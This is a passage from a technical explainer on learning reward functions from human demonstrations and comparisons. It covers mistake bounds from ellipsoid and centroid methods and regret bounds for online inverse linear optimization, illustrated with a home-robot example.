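Planning for different possible weights produces pairs that people with different values would rank differently. Tung and colleagues tested this on ten simulated people in each of three settings. The final correlation between estimated and true rewards was 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 for a delivery robot. The first two passed 0.95 within 4 and 10 questions, respectively. A baseline that varied the plan for its current best estimate leveled off around 0.6. Removing either the choice of environment or the planning for different weights slowed learning or made the result less accurate.

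They also asked 25 people to answer six questions per task with each of three methods. The table gives medians:

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories in random environments | Variations on the current best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
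| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead in correlation over random trajectories on the table task. However, the researchers told participants what to value rather than using their own values. Participants had to keep the arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, so that there would be a true reward to compare with. Correlation also doesn't measure the reward's scale, which a robot needs to weigh θ* against a task reward.

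### What a demonstration and a comparison each reveal

A comparison has only two possible answers, so it can provide at most 1 bit. A nine-step demonstration with five possible actions at each step could in principle provide about 20 bits. Bajgar and colleagues therefore expect comparisons to be generally less informative than demonstrations, but useful when people find it hard to demonstrate well.

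A comparison can still be the better question when the learner wants to know one particular thing. The robot could show its owner two clips, one with a step spent in the nursery and the other with a step spent at the dock. If the owner is as reliable with clips as with steering, so that c is again 5, the answer has a 95% chance of matching the owner's true preference. It provides 0.72 bits of information, almost five times as much as the step from the nursery. The demonstration revealed less because the owner was drawn to the garden under either reward, whereas the clips leave the garden out.

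*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) recommends asking for both demonstrations and comparisons. It describes demonstrations as coarse, high-level information and comparisons as a way to refine particular aspects. It also proves that collecting demonstrations first provides at least as much information as collecting comparisons first. The learner can then use the demonstrations to choose its comparisons.

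### What questions in one environment leave open

Choosing a better starting state does not remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. In the two-place home, demonstrations from either place show only that b + 0.9k = 0.27, where b is the extra reward for heading to the hallway and k is the extra reward for being there.

Comparisons can go further. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited answers would reveal in a single environment:

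| Data from a person whose error rates the learner knows | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Potential shaping, and rewards in places the person cannot reach |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping that shifts all starting states equally, and rewards in places the person cannot reach |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for steps that are impossible |

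For example, the owner could compare two single steps from the dock, one heading for the hallway and one staying. Neither step begins in the hallway, so the difference in reward is b alone. If the owner chooses each equally often, b is 0, and the demonstrations then give k = 0.30. But this works only if the owner judges each step by itself. An owner who also considers where the robot ends up would compare b + 0.9k with 0, just as in a demonstration.

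The exact result also depends on errors becoming rarer at a known rate as the difference in reward between the options grows. Comparisons without errors show only which option is better, so they can't determine the reward's scale. The scale also can't be determined if the error rate is unknown, as with demonstrations.

No choice of starting state, length or pair of real trajectories can reveal the value of a place that the environment makes unreachable. If the garden door stays locked, the robot can learn the garden's value only by showing its owner clips of an imagined home where the door is open, as CRED does with imagined streets and tables.

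## Counting mistakes when the tasks are chosen by an adversary

Most learners rarely get to choose their tasks. Amin and colleagues proved that a learner can still keep its total number of mistakes below a fixed limit, even if the tasks never end, nature picks the worst possible ones, and a person gives demonstrations only after mistakes.

### Policies as vectors

The loss in task t is (θ* + R_t) · (η*_t − η_t), so the learner can treat an environment as a list of occupancy vectors, one per policy, and look for the one with the largest dot product with θ* + R_t. Researchers call this a linear bandit problem.

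The entries of an occupancy vector add up to 1, so one of them is redundant. The learner subtracts the reference state's task reward from every entry of R_t and drops that state from all the vectors. The occupancy vector's remaining d entries are never negative and add up to at most 1. In the home, the dock is the reference state, and settling in the garden becomes (0.1, 0, 0.9), where the entries are for the hallway, nursery and garden.

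With all doors open, the robot has two options at the dock, four in the hallway and two in each of the other places, which makes 32 policies. Starting from the dock, they produce only seven different vectors. A home with a thousand places and two options in each would have 2^1000 policies, but the learner needn't list them, because finding the best policy for a given reward is an ordinary planning problem. The limit on mistakes depends on how much the learner has yet to find out about θ*, which has only d entries, and not on the number of policies.

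*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar reduction for a map service. The service recommends a route, then uses the route the user actually takes to estimate how the user weighs travel time against distance or the number of turns. The paper's guarantees don't depend on the number of possible routes.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

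Amin and colleagues keep track of the possible rewards with an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball. Their learner follows these steps:

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every candidate reward. If each entry can be anything from −1 to 1, this is a ball of radius √d around 0.
2. When nature reveals E_t and R_t, use the center c_t of the ellipsoid as the estimate of θ* and propose the policy that is optimal for c_t + R_t.
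3. If the person accepts the policy, leave the ellipsoid as it is.
4. If the person demonstrates η*_t instead, keep only the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c_t) · (η*_t − η_t) ≥ 0.
5. Replace this half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and return to step 2.

Step 5 keeps the calculations simple, since a center and a d × d matrix are enough to describe an ellipsoid. The learner doesn't need to know ε, because only the person uses it.

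*Learning from Rational Behavior* (Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) had already used the ellipsoid method to limit mistakes in a similar problem. Its learner predicts the choices of an organization whose members have hidden preferences. The prices and the members who make the decision change from day to day, but the learner knows both. The paper counts every wrong prediction as a mistake and leaves more lenient measures as an open problem. The tolerance ε is one such measure.

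### Two mistakes in the home

The home robot begins with an estimate of 0 for every place. For the cleaning errand with the garden locked, it therefore proposes to clean the nursery, which loses 0.54 as before, and the owner demonstrates staying in the hallway. The difference between the two vectors is

η*_t − η_t = (1, 0, 0) − (0.1, 0.9, 0) = (0.9, −0.9, 0)

The robot therefore keeps the half of the ball where the hallway is worth at least as much as the nursery. At the center of the new ellipsoid, the hallway is worth 0.31, the nursery −0.31 and the garden 0. If the same task came up again, the robot would stay in the hallway.

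Suppose nature now makes the garden available and sets no errand. The robot proposes the hallway again, although the owner would rather have it in the garden. After this second mistake, the center of the ellipsoid moves to 0.05 for the hallway, −0.39 for the nursery and 0.35 for the garden. The estimate for the hallway is now worse, but the robot would make the right choice in both tasks. Each mistake reduced the ellipsoid's volume by 16%.

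### Why the mistakes run out

Theorem 2 of Amin and colleagues bounds the number of mistakes. The proof shows that every mistake shrinks the ellipsoid by a certain factor, but a small region around θ* always remains inside it.

Write v_t for η*_t − η_t. If the learner makes a mistake, then (θ* + R_t) · v_t > ε. The learner's proposal was optimal for c_t + R_t, so (c_t + R_t) · v_t ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the task reward:

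(θ* − c_t) · v_t > ε

This means that θ* is in the half that the learner keeps, and some way from the cut. To see how far, take any reward θ in the discarded half, where (θ − c_t) · v_t < 0. Subtracting again gives

(θ* − θ) · v_t > ε

The entries of each occupancy vector add up to at most 1, so the absolute values of the entries of v_t add up to at most 2. If θ is within ε/2 of θ* in every entry, the left side is at most ε, so θ is never discarded. All such θ form a box around θ* that no cut touches. Part of the box may lie outside the original cube of candidates, but even if θ* is a corner of the cube, the overlap of the two contains a ball of radius ε/4.

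The other half of the proof is a standard result about ellipsoids. After a cut through the center, the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one. Checking this for a ball is enough, because stretching space can turn a ball into any ellipsoid and changes all volumes by the same factor. An ellipsoid around half a ball has to extend beyond it, which adds back most of the volume the cut removed. With ten unknown entries, the new ellipsoid has about 95% of the old volume.

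A ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d and can never become smaller than a ball of radius ε/4. After M mistakes,

(√d)^d · e^(−M/(2(d+1))) ≥ (ε/4)^d

Taking logarithms and solving for M gives

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the learner makes at most 1,064 mistakes. For the home robot, with its three unknown rewards, the limit is 101.

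The theorem holds even if nature chooses each task in response to the learner's earlier proposals, but it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Nature can repeat familiar tasks for a long time and then set an unfamiliar one that the learner gets wrong. Losses below ε don't count as mistakes, so their total can keep growing. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by bounding the total loss in a closely related setting.

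### Mistakes that no learner can avoid

Amin and colleagues also proved that some dependence on d is unavoidable. For every algorithm, including randomized ones, there is a hidden reward and a sequence of tasks that cause Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes on average (Ω means "at least a constant multiple of").

The adversary draws each entry of θ* at random between −1 and 1 and then asks about one entry at a time. For example, the robot starts at the dock and can either stay there or move to the garden for good. Staying is worth 0, and moving is worth θ*(garden) + R_t(garden). In the first task, R_t is 0, so the robot has to guess whether the garden's reward is positive. If ε is 0.1, either choice has a 45% chance of being a mistake, rather than 50%, because losses of up to 0.1 don't count. The adversary then asks the same question about every other place.

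In the second round, the robot knows roughly whether each reward is positive or negative. If the garden's reward is between 0 and 1, the adversary sets R_t(garden) to −0.5. The total is then between −0.5 and 0.5, so the robot has to guess again whether it is positive or negative. Each round halves the interval, and the adversary chooses a task reward that re-centers the interval on zero, so the robot's knowledge doesn't help it guess. This continues until the interval is so short that a wrong choice loses less than ε in reward.

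Amin and colleagues count only the rounds in which each question has at least a one-in-four chance of causing a mistake. If d is 10 and ε is 0.1, this guarantees two rounds of ten questions and an average of at least five mistakes. Counting the later rounds too raises the average to 14.6 mistakes, or 1.46 per entry. This figure comes from following both possible outcomes of each question, starting from an interval of length 2, until no more mistakes are possible. When the interval has length L, a mistake has probability 1/2 − ε/L and leaves an interval of length L/2 − ε, while an acceptable choice leaves one of length L/2 + ε.

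The adversary needs only two actions in each task, and Amin and colleagues show how to turn these tasks into ordinary environments. The result therefore holds for repeated inverse reinforcement learning as well as for linear bandits in general.

A learner that picks its own tasks avoids these mistakes by using the parallel binary search, which needs only five demonstrations to find ten rewards precisely enough that no later policy loses more than 0.1. The adversary asks the same kind of question, but only one per task, and the learner must act before it gets the answer.

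### Acting on the centroid

The upper bound of Amin and colleagues is larger than their lower bound by a factor of about d. *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016) traces this kind of inefficiency to step 5 of the ellipsoid method, where the new ellipsoid adds back most of what the cut removed. As a result, removing a constant fraction of the volume takes about d cuts. With d = 10, halving the volume takes 14 cuts.

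The learner can leave out step 5 and keep the exact shape that remains after each cut. It starts with the cube of candidate rewards and uses the centroid of the remaining shape, the average of all its points, as its estimate. Ideally, each mistake would halve the volume. But as Gollapudi and colleagues point out, the learner must choose its estimate before it knows the direction of the cut, which depends on what the person then demonstrates. It therefore needs a point through which any cut splits the volume fairly evenly.

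The centroid is such a point. In 1960, Branko Grünbaum proved that any plane through the centroid of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. In a triangle, for example, the most uneven cut through the centroid runs parallel to a side and splits the area into 4/9 and 5/9.

The rest of the proof of Theorem 2 still applies. Each mistake now leaves at most 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, of the volume. The shape starts as a cube with sides of length 2 and always contains a cube with sides of length ε/2, so

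2^d · 0.632^M ≥ (ε/2)^d

and therefore

M ≤ d ln(4/ε) / 0.459

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 80 mistakes instead of 1,064. The table compares the two upper bounds with the average number of mistakes that the adversary causes:

| | d = 3, ε = 0.1 | d = 10, ε = 0.1 | d = 10, ε = 0.01 | d = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid algorithm, at most | 101 | 1,064 | 1,571 | 121,027 |
| Centroid, at most | 24 | 80 | 130 | 804 |
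| Any algorithm, at least | 4.4 | 14.6 | 30.8 | 146 |

The centroid bound grows at the same rate as the lower bound, so no algorithm can have a guarantee that is better by more than a constant factor.

Lobel and colleagues come close to stating this result. They study contextual search, in which the learner guesses the dot product of a hidden vector with a known one, such as the right dose of a drug for a patient with certain features. The learner then finds out only whether its guess was too high or too low. In an appendix, they observe that a learner that also knew when its guess was off by more than ε could halve the volume after each such error, and so would make only O(d log(1/ε)) of them. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the person provides this extra signal.

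Both upper bounds also apply if the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a state, such as how noisy or how crowded a room is, with d as the number of features. For ε = 0.1, the centroid bound is 8,034 mistakes in a home with a thousand places whose rewards are unrelated, but 31 if three features determine all the rewards.

### Why the learner should ignore some evidence

The centroid learner makes only one cut per mistake, although a demonstration gives one inequality for every alternative policy. The consistent set contains only rewards that satisfy all of these inequalities, so it is smaller than the region the learner keeps.

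Using all the inequalities would break the proof. Suppose the owner's policy beats some alternative by only 0.001. The inequality for this pair makes a cut very close to θ*, which can remove part of the small cube that the proof needs to keep whole. After several such cuts, the remaining shape may be extremely thin in one direction but still wide in others. The learner can then keep making mistakes about the wide directions even though the shape's volume is tiny.

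Lobel and colleagues proved that this happens in contextual search. Their learner isn't told which guesses were bad, and if it cuts through the centroid after every guess, it can make Ω(d² log(1/(ε√d))) errors. They fix this by tracking the directions in which the shape is already thin. Before each guess, they expand the shape into a cylinder along those directions and use the cylinder's centroid, which reduces the errors to O(d log(d/ε)).

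The learner can safely sharpen the one cut it does make by discarding every reward θ for which (θ + R_t) · v_t < 0, instead of cutting through its own estimate. After the home robot's first mistake, this sharper cut accounts for the errand and recovers the minimum difference of 0.3 between the hallway and the nursery, which the original cut misses. It also keeps the small cube, because each discarded reward still satisfies (θ* − θ) · v_t > ε. The guarantee doesn't improve, since an adversary can choose tasks for which the two cuts are the same.

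### What it costs to find a centroid

Calculating a centroid exactly is #P-hard, which means no known method is fast for every shape in many dimensions. Lobel and colleagues instead use a random walk inside the shape to estimate the centroid to within a distance ρ in about d⁴/ρ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

An estimate of the centroid is good enough. Lobel and colleagues show that if the estimate is off by at most 1/(d + 1)² of the shape's width in the direction of the cut, each side of the cut still has at least 1/e² of the volume. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this raises the limit to 253 mistakes, still far below 1,064. Gollapudi and colleagues use a more precise version of Grünbaum's theorem for inexact centroids. By their formula, an error of 1/2,200 of the width raises the limit only from 80 to 83.

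Centroid methods have a reputation for being slow. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, estimate that one of them takes on the order of d⁵T³ operations per task, where T is the total number of tasks. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) attributes this slowness to the shape's description, which gets longer as the tasks go on. This matters less when the learner cuts only after mistakes. With ten unknown rewards, the shape never has more than 100 faces, 20 from the original cube and at most 80 from cuts. The learner also needs a new centroid only after a mistake. In all other tasks, it just plans with its current estimate, as it would with the ellipsoid algorithm.

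### The person as judge

Both algorithms rely on the person to judge every policy the learner proposes. Amin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the person only has to say whether the loss is above ε, not how large it is. They also suggest that a bad policy shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to notice that it is bad.

The first argument is convincing, but the learner would gain a lot from knowing the exact loss, as Cai and colleagues show for a related problem. In the home robot's first mistake, knowing that the loss was 0.54 would turn the inequality into an equation, and the robot could work out that the hallway's reward exceeds the nursery's by exactly 0.90. Suppose the learner always plans with an estimate that satisfies every equation so far. If v_t is a combination of earlier differences, the estimate gives its correct value, and the learner loses nothing.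 Each mistake must therefore add a new direction, so the learner makes at most d mistakes, no matter how small ε is. With d = 10, that is at most 10 mistakes instead of 80.

Yes-or-no judgments lead to extra mistakes, but they are much easier for the owner than expressing every loss in units of the task reward. The judgments don't have to be precise either. If the owner sometimes rejects policies that lose as little as 0.01, the proof works with 0.01 in place of 0.1, and the centroid bound rises from 80 to 130.

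The demonstration doesn't have to be optimal. Cai and colleagues note that their guarantee requires only that the person does at least as well as the learner. Similarly, the proof of Theorem 2 requires only that the demonstration beats the learner's proposal by more than ε.

The second argument is weaker. A person may overlook a loss because the harm comes later or because they don't know that a better policy exists. If the home robot spends its time in the nursery while the owner is out, the owner may not complain, but would have objected if they had seen it. The learner doesn't change its estimate after an overlooked mistake, so it can repeat the mistake any number of times. Theorem 2 limits only the mistakes that the person notices.

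### Demonstrations instead of judgments

The person could instead demonstrate a policy in every task and never judge the learner's policy. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Joshi and colleagues for this kind of feedback. Their learner has a finite list of rules, each of which classifies every action as acceptable or unacceptable. If the true rule is on the list and every demonstration is acceptable under it, the learner can keep its mistakes to at most log₂ of the number of rules.

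We can apply this result here by rounding the rewards. We divide the range of each entry of θ* into 4/ε intervals of length ε/2 and use the midpoints as candidate values. For each candidate reward, we call a policy acceptable if it loses at most ε/2 under that reward. One candidate is within ε/4 of θ* in every entry. Under this candidate, all of the person's demonstrations are acceptable, and every policy that loses more than ε under θ* is unacceptable.

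The learner can then choose its policies by a weighted vote:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. In each task, propose the policy that is acceptable under the candidates with the largest total weight.
3. After the demonstration, remove every candidate under which the demonstrated policy is unacceptable.
4. Double the weight of each remaining candidate under which the learner's own policy was unacceptable.

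The total weight never increases. The learner's policy got at least as many votes as the demonstrated one, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds. The weight of the candidate closest to θ* doubles with every mistake but can't exceed the total, so the learner makes at most d log₂(4/ε) mistakes.

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 53 mistakes, which is lower than the centroid bound. But the person has to demonstrate every task, however well the learner is doing. The vote is also impractical because it involves 40^10 (about 10 quadrillion) candidates.

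In some problems, the learner can tell from the demonstrations when it has made a mistake. If the best policy always beats every other by more than ε, the learner has made a mistake exactly when its proposal differs from the demonstration. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) uses such a margin for problems whose options consist of whole numbers. With this margin, a learner that updates its estimate only after mistakes makes a limited number of them, regardless of the number of tasks. Many everyday tasks have no such margin, because two routes or two ways of cleaning a room may be almost equally good.

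### Wrong answers

Neither the ellipsoid algorithm nor the centroid method can recover reliably from a wrong answer. If the owner rejects a good policy and demonstrates a worse one, the learner may discard the half that contains θ*.

*Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider, 2022) avoids this in contextual search by never ruling out any possible hidden vector. Instead, the learner gives each one a weight. After each answer, it multiplies the weights on the side that the answer supports by 3/2 and those on the other side by 1/2. It leaves the weights in a narrow band around its guess unchanged. A wrong answer can at most halve the weight near the true vector, while a correct answer to a bad guess increases that weight by half, so each wrong answer adds fewer than two bad guesses to the limit. With C wrong answers, the learner makes O(C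 + d log(1/ε)) bad guesses, and it doesn't need to know C or which guesses were bad.

This method does not carry over directly to repeated inverse reinforcement learning. In contextual search, the learner knows the direction of the cut before it guesses, so it can place the guess where the weights on the two sides balance. A learner that proposes policies finds out the direction only afterward, from the demonstration. The method is also slow, because its running time over T rounds grows roughly as T^d.

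## Bounding the total loss over all tasks

A limit on the number of mistakes does not bound the total loss, because losses of ε or less don't count as mistakes. The person gives no demonstration after such a loss, so the learner can repeat it forever. After its two mistakes, the home robot estimates the hallway's reward at 0.05, although the owner values it at 0.30. Suppose the garden stays locked and a daily errand subtracts 0.25 from the hallway's reward. The owner's total for the hallway is then 0.05, so the robot should go there. The robot estimates the total at −0.20, so it stays at the dock and loses 0.05 each day. This isn't a mistake when ε is 0.1. After 1,000 days, the robot has lost 50.

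### A demonstration in every task

In a closely related problem, the person demonstrates in every task, and the learner tries to keep its total loss small. Gollapudi and colleagues call this contextual recommendation, while most later papers call it online inverse linear optimization. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a medical resident who learns from an attending physician. For each patient, the resident recommends one of a few possible treatments, then sees which one the attending chooses but not why.

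Every option is a vector, and the person picks the one with the largest dot product with a hidden vector. Occupancy vectors are one kind of option, so repeated tasks fit this description. The learner's regret after T tasks is the sum of its losses:

regret = Σ (θ* + R_t) · (η*_t − η_t)

Unlike in the 2017 protocol, nobody judges the learner's proposals. The learner sees what the person does in every task, but if the person's policy differs from its own, it can't tell whether the learner's policy was just as good. It doesn't see the size of a loss in either protocol.

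The scaling also differs. Most results on contextual recommendation assume that the hidden vector and all options have Euclidean length at most 1. Occupancy vectors satisfy this, since their entries are never negative and add up to at most 1. But a reward vector with d entries between −1 and 1 can have length √d, which multiplies every regret bound by √d.

### The task reward as an extra coordinate

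In contextual recommendation, the person has only a hidden vector and no known task reward. We can still include R_t by adding one coordinate to every vector. An option x becomes x′ = (x, R_t · x), and the hidden reward becomes θ′ = (θ*, 1). Then

θ′ · x′ = θ* · x + R_t · x

which is the person's full value for the option.

In the cleaning errand, the task reward is 0.2 in the hallway and 0.5 in the nursery. The hallway policy (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0.2), and the nursery policy (0.1, 0.9, 0) becomes (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.47). With θ′ = (0.30, −0.60, 0.85, 1), their values are 0.50 and −0.04, as before.

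The last entry is known to be 1, which fixes the scale of the others, but a general algorithm learns the last entry as if it were unknown.

### A game with a hidden point

Gollapudi and colleagues reduce contextual recommendation to a simpler game. A point θ* is hidden in a known region. In each round, the learner names a point p_t. An adversary sees it and answers with a direction v_t of length 1 in which θ* lies at least as far as p_t does. The learner's loss in the game is the distance between the two points in this direction:

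r_t = (θ* − p_t) · v_t ≥ 0

To play this game with repeated tasks, the learner uses p_t as its estimate of θ* and proposes an optimal policy for p_t + R_t. After the demonstration, it calculates δ_t = η*_t − η_t and scales it to length 1 to get v_t. If δ_t is 0, the learner has lost nothing and skips the round.

The proposal was optimal for p_t + R_t, so (p_t + R_t) · δ_t ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the loss removes the task reward, as in the proof of Theorem 2:

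loss = (θ* + R_t) · δ_t ≤ (θ* − p_t) · δ_t = ‖δ_t‖ r_t ≤ 2 r_t

The length ‖δ_t‖ of δ_t is at most 2 because both options have length at most 1. The total loss is therefore at most twice the regret in the game, and the learner doesn't need the extra coordinate.

Suppose the robot starts with p₁ = 0 and gets the cleaning errand. It proposes the nursery, the owner demonstrates the hallway, and δ₁ is (0.9, −0.9, 0), with length 1.27. The loss in the game is 0.64, which multiplied by 1.27 gives 0.81, while the real loss is 0.54. The difference of 0.27 is the amount by which the robot preferred its own policy.

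The ellipsoid algorithm and similar methods don't necessarily keep the total loss small in this game. Their standard guarantees bound the number of rounds until one cut passes close to the hidden point. Gollapudi and colleagues point out that later cuts may still pass far from it, so the total loss can keep growing.

### From √T to log T

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the problem in 2017 and proved a limit of order √T. As *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* explains, they treated each demonstration as a cost on the learner's estimate and used standard methods such as gradient descent. In the game, this means moving the estimate a small step α in the direction of each answer. The squared distance to θ* changes as follows:

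‖p_{t+1} − θ*‖² = ‖p_t − θ*‖² − 2α r_t + α²

A large loss brings the estimate much closer to θ*, but every step also adds α² to the bound on their squared distance, because the estimate may overshoot. Let L be the greatest possible length of θ*. If the learner starts at 0, summing over T rounds gives a regret of at most L²/(2α) + αT/2. Setting α = L/√T makes this bound L√T, which doubles when the number of tasks quadruples.

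A smaller limit is possible because the person's choice is optimal for the same θ* that determines the losses. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel used this to reach d⁴ log T, and Gollapudi and colleagues improved the limit to d log T. Their learner keeps the set of rewards that fit all answers so far, adds a border of width 1/T around it, and uses the centroid of the enlarged set as its estimate. The border keeps the set from becoming so thin that its volume no longer measures how much the learner has left to learn.

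If the set is at least 50d/T wide in the direction of the answer, the cut removes at least a tenth of the enlarged volume. This volume can't fall below that of a ball of radius 1/T, so such cuts happen only O(d log T) times. In each of the remaining rounds the learner loses less than 50d/T, so these losses total at most 50d.

Gollapudi and colleagues also found the first limit that doesn't depend on T. Every convex set contains an ellipsoid that would cover the whole set if enlarged d times. The learner names the center of this ellipsoid, and the proof uses borders of width 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on instead of a single width. The limit is of order d^(2d+2), or exp(O(d log d)). Without the constant factor, this is 6,561 for three unknown rewards and 10²² for ten.

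*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) proved a bound of order d log T on the total loss for a much faster learner, which stores only its estimate and a d × d matrix. The matrix records the directions of earlier answers, and the learner takes shorter steps in directions it has often seen. The proof compares the total loss with the sum of the squared losses. Each loss r_t lies between 0 and a maximum B, so r_t² is at most B r_t. With a suitable parameter setting, the squares account for at most a fifth of the total loss, and the rest is of order d log T.

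That learner must project its estimate back into the allowed region after each update, which is often the slowest step. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, March 2026) removes the projection. Multiplying an estimate by a positive number doesn't change which option is best, so the learner can let its estimate grow. With task rewards, this works only for the extended vector θ′, because the weight on R_t must grow with the estimate of θ*.

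### Limits that hold for any number of tasks

Several researchers had asked whether a limit could be both independent of T and polynomial in d. In *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (August 2026), Dewasurendra proved a limit of order d by extending the weighted vote of Joshi and colleagues. With a single tolerance ε, losses below ε can still add up to εT, and the best choice of ε gives a limit of d log T again.

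Dewasurendra's learner holds one vote for all tolerances at once. The candidates for tolerance number j start with a total weight of 2^−j, and each group halves the tolerance of the group before. All of them vote on the same policy, since separate learners for each tolerance would propose different policies. The total weight still never increases, and each group contains a candidate close to θ* that never drops out. For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem gives

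number of tasks with a loss above 2^(1−j) ≤ (j + 1)d + j

for every j at the same time. The learner can lose more than 1 at most 2d + 1 times, and more than 1/2 at most 3d + 2 times. Each halving of the loss adds only d + 1 to the count, so the sum converges. If no policy can lose more than 2, which is always true without task rewards, the total loss is at most 6d + 4. For the home robot, this is 22.

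The method is far too slow for more than a few unknown rewards because the number of candidates grows as T raised to a power proportional to d. The winning policy also may not be optimal for any single reward, so the learner gets no estimate of θ*.

A month later, Cai and colleagues reached order d with a fast method that does keep an estimate. Like the 2025 learner, theirs stores a matrix, which we can call G_t. It starts as the identity matrix I, and the updates are

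s_t = √(v_tᵀ G_t⁻¹ v_t)

G_{t+1} = G_t + (τ / s_t) v_t v_tᵀ

p_{t+1} = p_t + α G_{t+1}⁻¹ v_t

The number s_t is close to 1 when the direction is new and small when it is familiar. The penalty for overshooting is now at most α² s_t² instead of α², so the regret stays finite if the sum of the s_t² is finite.

Dividing τ by s_t makes this sum finite. With one unknown reward, G_t is a number and s_t² = 1/G_t. The division makes G_t grow like t², so s_t² shrinks like 1/t² and the sum stays below a fixed limit. Without the division, each round would add τ to G_t, s_t² would shrink like 1/t, and the sum would grow like log T. For d unknown rewards, Cai and colleagues proved that the regret in the game is at most 6√3 · dL. Apart from planning, each task takes about d² operations.

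Later in September, Sakaue (2026) lowered the order from d to √d in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*. The learner again works at many scales, but replaces Dewasurendra's votes with matrices that compare pairs of options. It then picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative looks better on average under the current matrices. For vectors of length 1, the average regret is at most 2²¹√d, or about two million times √d. Cai and colleagues' limit is smaller unless there are more than about ten billion unknown rewards. Sakaue's method also has no polynomial bound on its running time.

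### Updates that the learner can take back

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues bounded the total loss at order √d with a deterministic, polynomial-time method that has small constants. They started from the method of Cai and colleagues, in which every update of the matrix is permanent.

Permanent updates have to be small. Each one stretches distances in the direction v_t, so the remaining gap between the estimate and θ* is measured as larger afterward. This increase grows with r_t², while the progress from moving the estimate grows only with r_t. Cai and colleagues limit the increase by making both τ and α proportional to 1/d, but the short steps make their loss bound larger by a factor of √d.

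Gupta and colleagues make larger updates but remove each one when the estimate has moved far enough. At any time, the matrix is

G = I + Σ γ_i v_i v_iᵀ

where the sum runs over the updates that are still active. Each update has a slab, the region between two parallel planes, and stays active only while the estimate is inside it. In each round, the learner follows these steps:

1. Move the estimate from p_t in the direction G⁻¹v_t for a time α.
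2. If it reaches the edge of an active update's slab on the way, remove that update from G and continue in the new direction G⁻¹v_t.
3. At the end point p_{t+1}, calculate s_t from v_t and the current G.
4. Add a new update with weight γ_t = 1/(8s_t²). Its slab contains every point within 4αs_t² of p_{t+1}, measured in the direction v_t.

Without step 2, the estimate could get stuck. If the adversary gives the same direction in every round, each update makes the next step only 8/9 as long, so all steps together cover at most 9α. With 100 unknown rewards, α is L/30, so an estimate that starts at a distance L from θ* covers at most 30% of that distance and loses at least 0.7L in every round. With step 2, the first update disappears in the seventh round, and the steps stop shrinking.

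### Why the penalties cancel

The proof follows the squared distance between the estimate and θ*, measured with the matrix G. Moving the estimate lowers this quantity by 2αr_t, apart from an overshoot of at most α²s_t². Let a be the gap that remains in the direction v_t. Adding the update raises the squared distance by γ_t a². If the estimate has moved a further distance Δ in this direction by the time the learner removes the update, the removal lowers it by γ_t(a − Δ)². The net cost is

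γ_t [a² − (a − Δ)²] = γ_t (2aΔ − Δ²)

The a² terms cancel, and what remains grows only in proportion to the gap. At the edge of the slab, |Δ| = 4αs_t², so γ_t|Δ| = α/2. The aΔ term therefore cancels at most half of the 2αr_t of progress, and the −Δ² term is large enough to offset the overshoot. An update that the learner removes thus lowers the squared distance by at least αr_t, counting both its addition and its removal.

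This is also why the learner has to remove an update exactly at the edge. If it removed it earlier, the −Δ² term might not cover the overshoot. If it checked only after finishing the step, Δ could be much larger, and the aΔ term could exceed the progress.

Some updates are never removed. Each of these leaves a cost of at most (9/8)α²s_t², and their s_t² add up to at most 9d. The squared distance starts at no more than L² and can't become negative. With α = L/(3√d), this gives

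regret in the game ≤ (51/8) √d L ≈ 6.4 √d L

With the factor of two from the reduction, the total loss is below 13√d when all vectors have length at most 1.

Automated research systems found both this proof and the main result of Cai and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues used Colosseum, a system built on the Gemini 4 model. They also provide a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

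The table gives the order of each limit for vectors of length at most 1. The last column leaves out constant factors and, except for Sakaue's method, the time to find the best option:

| Source | Total loss | Work in task t |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 | √T | d |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021 | d log T | Polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021 | exp(O(d log d)) | Polynomial in d and T |
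| *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, 2025 | d log T | d² and a projection |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | d | T to a power of order d |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | d | d² |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | √d on average | (dT) to a power of order d |
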